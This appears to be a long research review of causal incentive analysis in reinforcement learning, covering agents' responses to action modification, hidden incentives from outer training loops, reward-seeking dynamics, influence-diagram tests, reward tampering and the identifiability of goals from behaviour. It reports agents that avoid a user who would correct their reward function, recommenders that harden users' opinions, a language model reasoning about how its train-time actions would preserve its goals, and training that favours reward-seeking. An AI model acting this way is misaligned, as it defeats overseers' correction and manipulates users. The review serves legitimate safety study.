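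The icy floor can illustrate the difference if we treat the side the mouse aims for as its chosen action and the side it reaches as its executed action. Suppose the floor is so slippery that the mouse reaches the side it aims for only 25 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Before stepping onto the ice, the mouse can choose a dry floor instead, where it never slips and the cheese is on the right 60 per cent of the time. The learning algorithm records executed actions.

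| Learning rule | Estimated value of the ice | What the mouse learns to do | Actual chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.90 | go to the ice, aim right | 0.30 |
| SARSA, using the next action the policy would choose | 0.90 | go to the ice, aim right | 0.30 |
| SARSA, using the next action the mouse executes | 0.30 | go to the dry floor, aim right | 0.60 |
| Direct search for the policy with the most reward | 0.70 | go to the ice, aim left | 0.70 |

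Q-learning learns that arriving on the right yields cheese 90 per cent of the time, and acts as if aiming right were enough to get there. Langlois and Everitt prove that, in general, its objective selects the policies that would be optimal if nothing modified the actions. The same is true of the version of SARSA that uses the policy's own next choice of action.

The version of SARSA that uses executed actions accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. Once on the ice, the mouse would still aim right. But when it chooses a floor, its estimate for the ice reflects where it would actually end up, so it avoids the ice. Langlois and Everitt also show that this objective sometimes has no solution, because changing the policy to suit the estimates can change the estimates.

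Direct search methods, such as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They use only this total and no information about how the environment works, so they adapt to modifications in every way that increases the reward.

If somebody sands the ice so that the mouse always reaches the side it aims for, the Q-learning mouse doesn't change its policy. The mouse trained with executed-action SARSA moves from the dry floor to the ice, and the one trained by direct search stays on the ice but now aims right. The grip of the ice therefore has a mechanism edge into these two policies but not into the Q-learner's.

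Whether there is a mechanism edge here depends on what the Q-learning algorithm records. If it recorded the side the mouse aimed for, the slipping would be part of the environment, and the mouse would learn to aim left.

An earlier experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues found that SARSA adapts to modifications and Q-learning doesn't. They suspected this was because SARSA is "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following. Langlois and Everitt's analysis rules this out, because both versions of SARSA are on-policy but only one adapts. Langlois and Everitt also proved that versions of Q-learning and SARSA converge to the objectives they analysed, and their experimental results were consistent with the theory.

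Which kind of response is better depends on the purpose. An agent that ignores modifications has no reason to work around a constraint, but it also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. A designer who draws an influence diagram of the true environment may predict the wrong behaviour. Langlois and Everitt instead diagram the problem that the algorithm solves, and their diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the modification to the executed action.

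### Dependence created by an outer loop

Many systems have a second optimisation process around the training algorithm. Engineers or an automatic procedure train several versions of a model and keep the best one. This outer loop can make a policy depend on things that the training algorithm ignores.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes or drives some of them away. Such a change may make it easier for the system to perform well, but its designers may not want it to exploit the change.

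Their simplest test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a learner and its future self. At each step the learner can cooperate, which lowers its current reward and raises its next one, or defect. The discount factor is 0, so a learner that optimises what its designers specified should always defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and occasionally replaces weak performers with copies of strong ones. With this outer loop, learners sometimes learned to cooperate.

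Suppose that cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next reward by 3. A learner that maximises only its current reward defects. Over ten steps, a learner that always cooperates loses 10 and gains 27 from the nine later rewards, for a total of 17, while one that always defects gets 0. If the outer loop compares learners every ten steps, it copies the cooperator. If the later benefit is 0.5 instead of 3, the cooperator's total falls to −5.5 and the outer loop copies the defector. The policy that survives therefore depends on the size of the delayed benefit, although the inner algorithm never responds to it.

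Krueger and his co-authors call the incentive hidden because it was in the environment from the start, and the outer loop only revealed it. In a simulated content-recommendation task, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the population of users. Q-learning also sometimes failed the simple test, so setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

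They addressed this by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment. In the example above, a learner that moves after every step leaves the benefit of cooperating to whichever learner comes next. Every learner is then equally likely to inherit a benefit, but cooperating still lowers a learner's own reward, so the outer loop favours defectors again.

These learners did not need to know that anything was selecting them, but a language model can also reason explicitly about its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that during standard behavioural evaluations, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding how to act. The environments did not mention training or future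 models.

In these cases the model considered how its present action could affect a later policy through a training update. A mechanised graph of a single episode leaves out this causal path. In the examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think the goals it was protecting matched its developers' intentions, but Højmark and Newman point out that the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals that did not match them.

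### Which strategies become common during training

How a policy depends on its environment also varies with where training starts. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from an earlier task. Language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula, inspired by population genetics, for how common such a habit becomes.

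The formula applies to GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at a task and reinforces each according to how much better than the group average it scored. This relative score is the attempt's advantage. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *f* of attempts, and those attempts have average advantage Ā, then each batch adds

c × f × Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, where *c* is a constant for the training recipe. Attempts without the behaviour get an equal push in the opposite direction. The log-odds of the behaviour therefore change at a rate of about 2c × g × f(1 − f), where *g* is the difference in average advantage between attempts with the behaviour and attempts without it.

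A rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it earns a high reward, because the algorithm has few chances to reinforce it. With *g* held constant, a behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of attempts takes about nine times as long to appear in half of them as one that starts in 1 per cent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Two models trained in the same environment for the same time can therefore end up with different strategies.

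The Beam developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative, but that it could change dramatically during training. Combining this initial frequency with the reward advantage gave better predictions. The developers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common, so that people can measure these pressures. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

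A simple calculation shows why the prediction is plausible. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can help in at most 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, and in at most ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Working out what the grader will reward is one such strategy, but careful arithmetic is another, so varied training need not produce a reward-seeker.

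*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when it would. The model divides attempts into those in which the agent reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. If *z* is the share of attempts with such reasoning, the expected reward in an environment is

z × (average reward with the reasoning) + (1 − z) × (average reward without it)

Both averages can improve with practice, and so can *z* when the reasoning increases reward. Each kind of improvement may also carry over to other environments. When reward-seeking gives an initial advantage and carries over well, while ordinary skills hardly carry over, reward-seeking becomes dominant above a critical number of environments. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. According to *Physics of RL*, plotting the critical number against the initial frequency of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales gives close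 to a straight line. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking skill and ordinary skill develop separately. One reader objected that thinking about the grader may be useless without the skills each task requires, in which case training should not favour it. A footnote to the post considers the case where the reward-seeker benefits from ordinary skills but not the reverse, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. The post recommends settling such questions through experiments on small language models, where researchers can measure or set how well each skill carries over.

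Evidence from trained models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which taught models what their graders wanted, found that it did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both results could be right, because the experiments used different starting models and different mixes of training environments, and on these accounts the outcome depends on both factors.

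## Which variables an agent has reason to influence

A designer often knows a system's objective and the causal structure of its environment before training. If the eventual policy will be optimal, the designer can work out which variables it would use as information and which it would try to change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) distinguishes four kinds of incentive and gives a test for each that needs only the graph of an influence diagram.

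### Four incentives in one recommender

Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and receives a reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to shift the user's opinions in order to get more clicks. The diagram has five nodes:

- H₁, the user's original opinions;
- M, a model of those opinions, which the system observes;
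- D, the posts it shows, which is the decision;
- H₂, the user's opinions after seeing the posts;
- U, the clicks, which are the utility.

The edges are H₁ → M, M → D, H₁ → H₂, D → H₂, D → U and H₂ → U.

For a version with numbers, suppose that half the users start with moderate opinions and half with hardened ones, and that M is accurate. Political posts harden moderate opinions, apolitical posts leave them alone, and nothing softens hardened opinions. The number of clicks per 100 posts depends on the posts and on the user's opinions after seeing them:

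| | Moderate opinions | Hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 30 | 20 |
| Political posts | 25 | 50 |

The best policy is to show everyone political posts. Moderate users harden, and all users then click 50 times.

The four incentives and their tests are as follows.

- **Value of information.** Observing the variable before deciding would raise the expected utility that the agent can attain. To test for this, add an information edge from the variable to D, treat D and its other parents as known, and check whether an unblocked path connects the variable to a utility node downstream of D.
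- **Response incentive.** Every optimal policy responds to the variable, so that changing it would sometimes change the decision. To test for this, delete the information edges from any observations that fail the previous test, then look for a directed path from the variable to D.
- **Value of control.** The agent could attain more utility if it also chose how the variable depends on its causes. The test is a directed path from the variable to a utility node, again after deleting the useless information edges.
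- **Instrumental control incentive.** The agent's decision can affect its utility by way of the variable. The test is a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through the variable.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive on a variable X compares two quantities:

E[U | observations] and E[U(X_d) | observations]

Whether an agent has an incentive to influence a variable X depends on two expected utilities. The first is that of an optimal policy. The second is that of the same policy when X takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. The incentive exists if, for some observations and some *d*, the two differ under every optimal policy. For example, a recommender gets 50 clicks when it shows political posts to a moderate user. It would have got 25 if the same posts had left the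 user with the opinions that apolitical posts produce, so the other 25 clicks come from the change in the user's opinions.

The graph gives these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions, H₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions, M | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions, H₂ | not defined | no | yes | yes |
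| Clicks, U | not defined | no | yes | yes |

Value of information is not defined for H₂ and U because the agent cannot observe the results of a decision before making it.

The original opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The recommender might do better if users arrived with different opinions, but its choice of posts can't change those opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that this distinction was needed because an earlier concept, which corresponds to value of control, implied that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way of doing so.

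A variable can also have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. Race has no value of information here because it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. But every optimal predictor still responds to race through the school, which makes it unfair by one formal definition, counterfactual fairness. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information because it would now improve the prediction.

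### What the graph can establish

A "yes" in the table means that the incentive arises under at least one choice of probabilities and utilities for the graph, and a "no" means that it arises under none. Everitt and colleagues prove this for all four tests, so no test that uses only the graph can do better.

With the numbers above, the recommender lacks incentives that the graph permits. The graph permits a response incentive on the user's original opinions, but political posts are best for every user, so the recommender has no reason to look at M. Influenced opinions also have no value of control, because the recommender already produces the opinions it would choose. Everitt and colleagues write in their work on reward tampering that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish that one exists. A diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

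Even when the incentive exists, a trained recommender may not act on it. The incentive concerns optimal policies, and the recommender may have explored too little to find one or have learned to pursue something other than clicks. A policy can also change a variable without an incentive. If opinions had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive over them, but posts it chose for other reasons could still shift them.

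An incentive also may not determine the agent's choice. Suppose political posts got 35 clicks from users with moderate opinions, instead of 25. The recommender would then show political posts even if opinions could not change, since apolitical posts get only 30. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because hardening them raises the clicks from 35 to 50. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention separately and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. Given the modeller's assumptions, the absence of such a path therefore rules out an intention, but the presence of one is not enough to show that the agent has it.

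### Several decisions

All four tests assume a single decision. They apply to bandits and prediction tasks, and also to a Markov decision process if the modeller treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision. To analyse one action among many, the modeller can fix the policy for the later actions, which turns those actions into chance nodes.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a proven test for value of information that handles several decisions directly. A soluble diagram is one with sufficient recall, meaning that there are no cycles among an agent's own decision rules. The test deletes useless information edges one by one, because removing one can make another useless. An observation can be valuable if and only if its edge remains at the end.

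The result does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose a mouse gets cheese if it makes the same move twice. The edge from the first move to the second remains after the deletions, but remembering the first move does not help a mouse that can plan to go right both times.

### Reward tampering as a path to utility

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent could change the parameters of its own reward function. Its action affects the next reward parameters, which affect the next reward (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂), so by the test above, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on its reward function. A similar path runs through the inputs to the reward function. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

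Everitt and colleagues examine several changes of objective that remove these paths. One is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function, so that a later change to the function no longer alters the rewards it is planning for. A longer path can remain, however:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The later reward function influences the agent's later action, which affects states that the agent cares about now. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the grid, where the initial function wrongly favours rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct the function, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions ignores this influence, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

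Alternatively, the reward can depend on what the user wants, with the user's feedback used only as evidence of it. In this model, the agent cannot change what the user wants, so it cannot tamper with the reward function. It still has a reason to make the feedback more informative, which could be welcome or could mean forcibly interrogating the user. The designers must also correctly specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. A third approach uses the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

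Designers can protect the reward function's inputs by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest observation. The agent then gains nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera, as long as it knows the diamond isn't real. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces them.

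These conclusions can change if the modeller has left out an edge. For instance, the diagrams for agents that use their current reward function assume that this function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Leaving one path out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these proposals. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A user's political opinions might be an example. The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions on reward that does not pass through the delicate parts.

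To calculate this, the designer chooses a default action and works out the values the delicate variables would take under it. The agent's own action determines everything else. In the recommender, the default could be to show apolitical posts, which leave opinions unchanged. For a moderate user, political posts now count as 25 clicks and apolitical posts as 30, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. For a hardened user, it still shows political posts, which count as 50 clicks compared with 20 for apolitical posts.

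The average falls from 50 clicks to 40 because the recommender no longer influences opinions as a means of getting clicks. It now also has a reason to observe M, the model of the user. Without M, it would show everyone political posts and score 37.5 under the new objective, while with M it scores 40. M therefore has a value of information of 2.5 clicks, up from zero when the recommender could make all users alike.

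An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes in the delicate variables that it didn't seek to cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' environments, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream, and the agent can use that way only after pushing the person into a river. The short way gives a reward of 10 and the long way gives 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way. But if a random exploratory action has already put the person in the river, the agent with the path-specific objective takes the short way.

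The method has two limitations. First, beyond a single time step, designers generally cannot identify the effect along selected paths from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. Second, removing the incentive does not prevent side effects. If political posts got 35 clicks from moderate users, the recommender would still show those posts under the path-specific objective, and opinions would harden. The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm.

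Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the content-recommendation simulation of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, treating users' preferences as delicate. The objectives reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The earlier remedy, moving learners between environments, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

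### When the diagram hides an incentive

*Agent Incentives* proposes protecting the user's opinions in another way, by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The prediction depends only on the posts and on M, so the edge M → U replaces H₂ → U. No path now leads from the posts through the influenced opinions to utility, so under the test the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions.

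Kenton and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on which records engineers used to fit the click model. Suppose the records come from a period when the platform showed some users mostly political posts. The opinions of users who began as moderates had hardened by the time they clicked, so the model predicts 50 clicks for political posts shown to a moderate user. The recommender therefore shows those posts, and the opinions of current moderates harden too. If users' opinions had not shifted in response to posts, the records would have contained 25 clicks instead of 50, and the recommender would have chosen apolitical posts.

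The policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, although the influence diagram shows no reason for it to. The mechanised graph shows this dependence as a path from the mechanism of H₂ to the mechanism of U and on to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. That interpretation is debatable for the recommender alone, because once the click model is fixed, the recommender gains nothing when a user's opinions actually change. But the whole system, including the fitting of the model, selects posts that harden opinions because users with hardened opinions click more, and the designers wanted to prevent this.

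Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They wrote that the model must predict whether the original user would click, and suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Such a model's prediction for political posts and moderate users would be close to 25. But both versions of the system have the same influence diagram, so the diagram cannot show which one is safe.

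Kenton and colleagues' other example comes from actor-critic learning, a common design in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. The critic outputs Q, an estimate of the reward for each possible action. The actor chooses the action A with the highest estimate, and A affects the state S and then the reward R. The critic's utility is −(R − Q(A))², so it does best when its estimate for the chosen action matches the reward.

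An actor-critic system as a whole seeks reward, but its causal diagram may not show this if the modeller treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. In that diagram, no directed path from Q to the critic's utility passes through S or R, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence the state or the reward. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used a diagram of this kind to question whether incentive analysis was reliable.

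The mistake is to treat the actor's choice as a chance node. The actor would choose differently if the critic's estimates followed a different rule, so its action is a decision, and the correct diagram has two agents. Single-agent tests do not apply to that diagram, and Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable concept would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic, A → S → R with R as the utility, is also accurate. In that diagram, there are instrumental control incentives on both the state and the reward, according to the usual test.

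Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming edges. Both examples break this condition. In the recommender, the utility's mechanism depends on how users react to posts, and in the faulty actor-critic diagram, the mechanism of a supposed chance node depends on the critic's policy.

They consider the condition often reasonable, because modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. It is harder to satisfy when the objective is learned, as when engineers fit a reward model to people's judgements. The modeller can sometimes repair the diagram by including the learning process. For example, if the platform keeps refitting the click model to its own users, the modeller can draw a path from today's posts through opinions and recorded clicks to tomorrow's click model and rewards. The ordinary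 test then detects the incentive. Kenton and colleagues leave a general method for dependent mechanisms to future work.

The same caution applies when an AI system draws the diagram. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds an influence diagram of its task, consults it before acting, and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect such a diagram, but they would also need to know what determined its mechanisms to judge the incentives it implies.

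## When behaviour identifies a goal

The incentive tests use a known utility to determine what an optimal agent would do. For an animal, or for a network that may not pursue its training reward, an observer instead has to infer the utility from the agent's behaviour, which is the problem studied in inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour in a single environment rarely identifies the utility, even with unlimited data and a perfectly rational agent.

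### Many rewards fit one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the ambiguity exactly in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for an environment with finitely many states. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action *a*, P_π the same table under the agent's policy, and R the list of rewards for the states. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action *a* and in every state,

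(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality means that the agent would never gain by taking action *a* once and then returning to its policy. Every reward that satisfies these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, explains the behaviour equally well.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices in any environment. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars.

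They call the more serious kind experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Either only x is rewarding, or square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths, may be rewarding too, though less so. Both rewards predict the same route in this maze, but not in a maze where y is 4 steps away and x is 11.

### Potential-based reward shaping

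Two rewards can also look completely different and still agree about what to do. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that the following change never alters which policies are optimal:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that states ending the episode must get zero. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

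For example, a mouse with γ = 0.9 can eat crumbs at once or walk through a corridor to cheese. The potential is 5 at the start and 20 in the corridor.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to crumbs (episode ends) | 8 | 8 + 0 − 5 = 3 |
| Start to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Corridor to cheese (episode ends) | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the original reward, the crumbs are worth 8 and the walk to the cheese is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the shaped reward, the crumbs are worth 3 and the walk is worth 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4. Both returns fall by 5, so the mouse still walks to the cheese. But because the shaped reward gives 13 for the corridor and −10 for the cheese, it seems to describe a mouse that likes corridors and dislikes cheese.

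The agreement depends on the discount factor. If γ drops to 0.5 and the rewards in the table stay the same, the original reward favours the crumbs, by 8 to 5, while the shaped reward favours the corridor, by 8 to 3. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if shaping at one discount factor leaves the data unchanged, the data cannot determine how the agent would rank policies at another, unless the agent's actions have no effect on the environment.

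### What different observations leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward would leave various kinds of data unchanged. The table gives some of their results, which assume unlimited data from a fixed environment.

| What the observer knows | What the reward could still be |
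|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any reward with the same optimal actions |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | The true reward after shaping, or after redistribution among outcomes |
| Noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour | The true reward, except for transitions that cannot happen |

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × advantage), where an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action. The frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse one action is than another, whereas a perfect agent's behaviour shows only which action is best. Skalse and colleagues point out that this benefit depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

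Redistribution among outcomes means changing the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average. On the icy floor, a mouse that aims right lands there with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the left. If landing on the right is worth 0.9 and landing on the left 0.1, aiming right is worth 0.70. Suppose instead that a mouse that aims right gets 0 for landing there and 2.8 for slipping to the left. Aiming right is still worth 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.70. If the rewards for aiming left stay the same, its value stays at 0.30, and no observation of the mouse's choices on this floor can show whether it likes cheese or likes slipping.

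Sand on the ice can distinguish the cheese-lover from the slip-lover. If the mouse never slips, the cheese-lover still aims right, which earns it 0.9 instead of 0.1. The slip-lover now gets 0 for aiming right and 0.1 for aiming left, so it aims left. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can imply any values for actions whose consequences differ in another. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as the state and action.

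### Planners and their mirror images

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and look for pairs of planner and reward that produce an observed policy. At least three always exist:

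- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Each of the other pairs of a goal and a way of choosing also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. A mouse that likes cheese and chooses well behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses what is worst for it. Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish them, because both mice follow it.

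Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. The policy can be computed from the planner and the reward in one more step, so its description need be hardly longer than theirs. The three pairs above add almost nothing to the description of the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A pair's mirror image adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity, but argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

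Mirror images are interchangeable for predicting behaviour, but if a machine infers people's preferences in order to satisfy them, choosing the wrong one would be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs assumptions about people's rationality or values that it cannot get from observation. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents and the identification results that follow both make such an assumption, that agents choose what is best for them.

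### Choosing environments to identify a reward

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter can learn by choosing the environments. Their method has two stages.

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Put states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other state. Its choices show which state of each pair it prefers. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so the number of candidates halves each time.
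2. **Measure the rest with gambles.** In each remaining state, let the agent either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The odds at which it switches give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, a bare floor least, and a warm square somewhere in between. If it leaves the warm square for a 50 per cent chance of cheese and otherwise the bare floor, but not for a 25 per cent chance, then the warm square is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale where the floor is 0 and cheese is 1. Each further experiment halves this range. With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

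The result needs strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, including new ones the experimenter invents. The experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any state, and must see what the agent would do everywhere. The reward must depend only on the state and must not be constant.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average. They did better with a series of mazes, each intended to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

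Later work asks what an observer can learn from environments that somebody else chose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. They prove that the rewards consistent with such an agent's policy are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

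where *v* can be any function of the state. The policy fixes the first term. The other two are potential-based shaping again, averaged over what happens next, and they leave one free number per state. In a second environment, the same reward must also fit a second policy. If the two environments differ enough, this removes all the freedom except for an added constant. Two discount factors in the same environment can do the same.

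Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify a goal. They do if the matrix formed by stacking their transition tables has a rank one less than twice the number of states. The paper also shows that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. For example, if a mouse can't affect the weather, its choices may never reveal that it loves sunshine.

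These results assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it can, shaping the reward with the agent's own discount factor preserves the optimal policies whatever the transitions are, so optimal behaviour can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Identification therefore comes partly from the experiments and partly from restrictions on what counts as a possible goal.

### The cheese and the lamp

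Suppose a heat lamp always stands beside the cheese on the icy floor, and both are on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse can see neither. It always goes right, and reaches both the cheese and the warmth 70 per cent of the time. It may want cheese, it may want warmth, or it may have a habit of going right. The table shows what each kind of mouse does once it has had time to adapt to a lasting change.

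| Usual positions | Wants cheese | Wants warmth | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the right | right | right | right |
| Both on the left | left | left | right |
| Cheese on the left, lamp on the right | left | right | right |
| Cheese on the right, lamp on the left | right | left | right |

Moving the cheese and lamp together shows whether a mouse goes right out of habit, but not whether it wants cheese or warmth. Moving only the cheese shows whether the mouse wants cheese, but a mouse that still goes right could want warmth or be following a habit. An experimenter needs at least two of these changes to tell all three mice apart.

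A mouse might also want both cheese and warmth. If it values cheese at 0.6 and warmth at 0.4, the experimenter can leave the lamp on the right 90 per cent of the time and gradually raise the chance that the cheese is on the left. The mouse switches from right to left when that chance reaches about 77 per cent. As in Amin and Singh's gambles, the switching point measures how strongly the mouse wants each thing.

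All this requires the mouse to find out about the change. Until it does, a mouse that wants cheese still goes right, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it wants warmth.

### Three conditions

A simple calculation shows what the experiment needs. Suppose that the mouse finds out about the cheese's move with probability *r*, and otherwise acts as if nothing had changed. Suppose also that it picks the side that seems best for its goal with probability *k*, and the other side by mistake. After the cheese moves to the left without the lamp, the chances that the mouse goes left are

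wants cheese: rk + (1 − r)(1 − k)

wants warmth: 1 − k

The difference is r(2k − 1). With r = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the chances are 0.50 and 0.20, so each trip to the left multiplies the odds of cheese over warmth by 2.5. The difference is zero in three cases, each corresponding to a condition for behaviour to reveal a goal.

**The candidate goals must favour different actions.** If the lamp moves with the cheese, the two formulas become identical, and no amount of data can distinguish the goals.

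**The policy must be able to register the change.** If r = 0, the mouse that wants cheese behaves like the one that wants warmth. A policy can register a change through observation or learning.

**The agent must be competent enough to act on its goal.** If the mouse picks the better side half the time (*k* = 0.5), it is choosing at random and its goal has no effect on its behaviour. If *k* is below one half, its behaviour suggests the opposite goal. A mouse that hates cheese but picks the better side only 20 per cent of the time goes to the cheese as often as a mouse that likes cheese and picks the better side 80 per cent of the time.

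The observer therefore needs separate evidence of competence, for example from a task where the agent's goal is already known. Even then, the agent's behaviour can depend as much on its beliefs as on its goal. For example, a mouse that heads for a lamp may want cheese and believe the cheese is there.

### What training selects for and what the policy tracks

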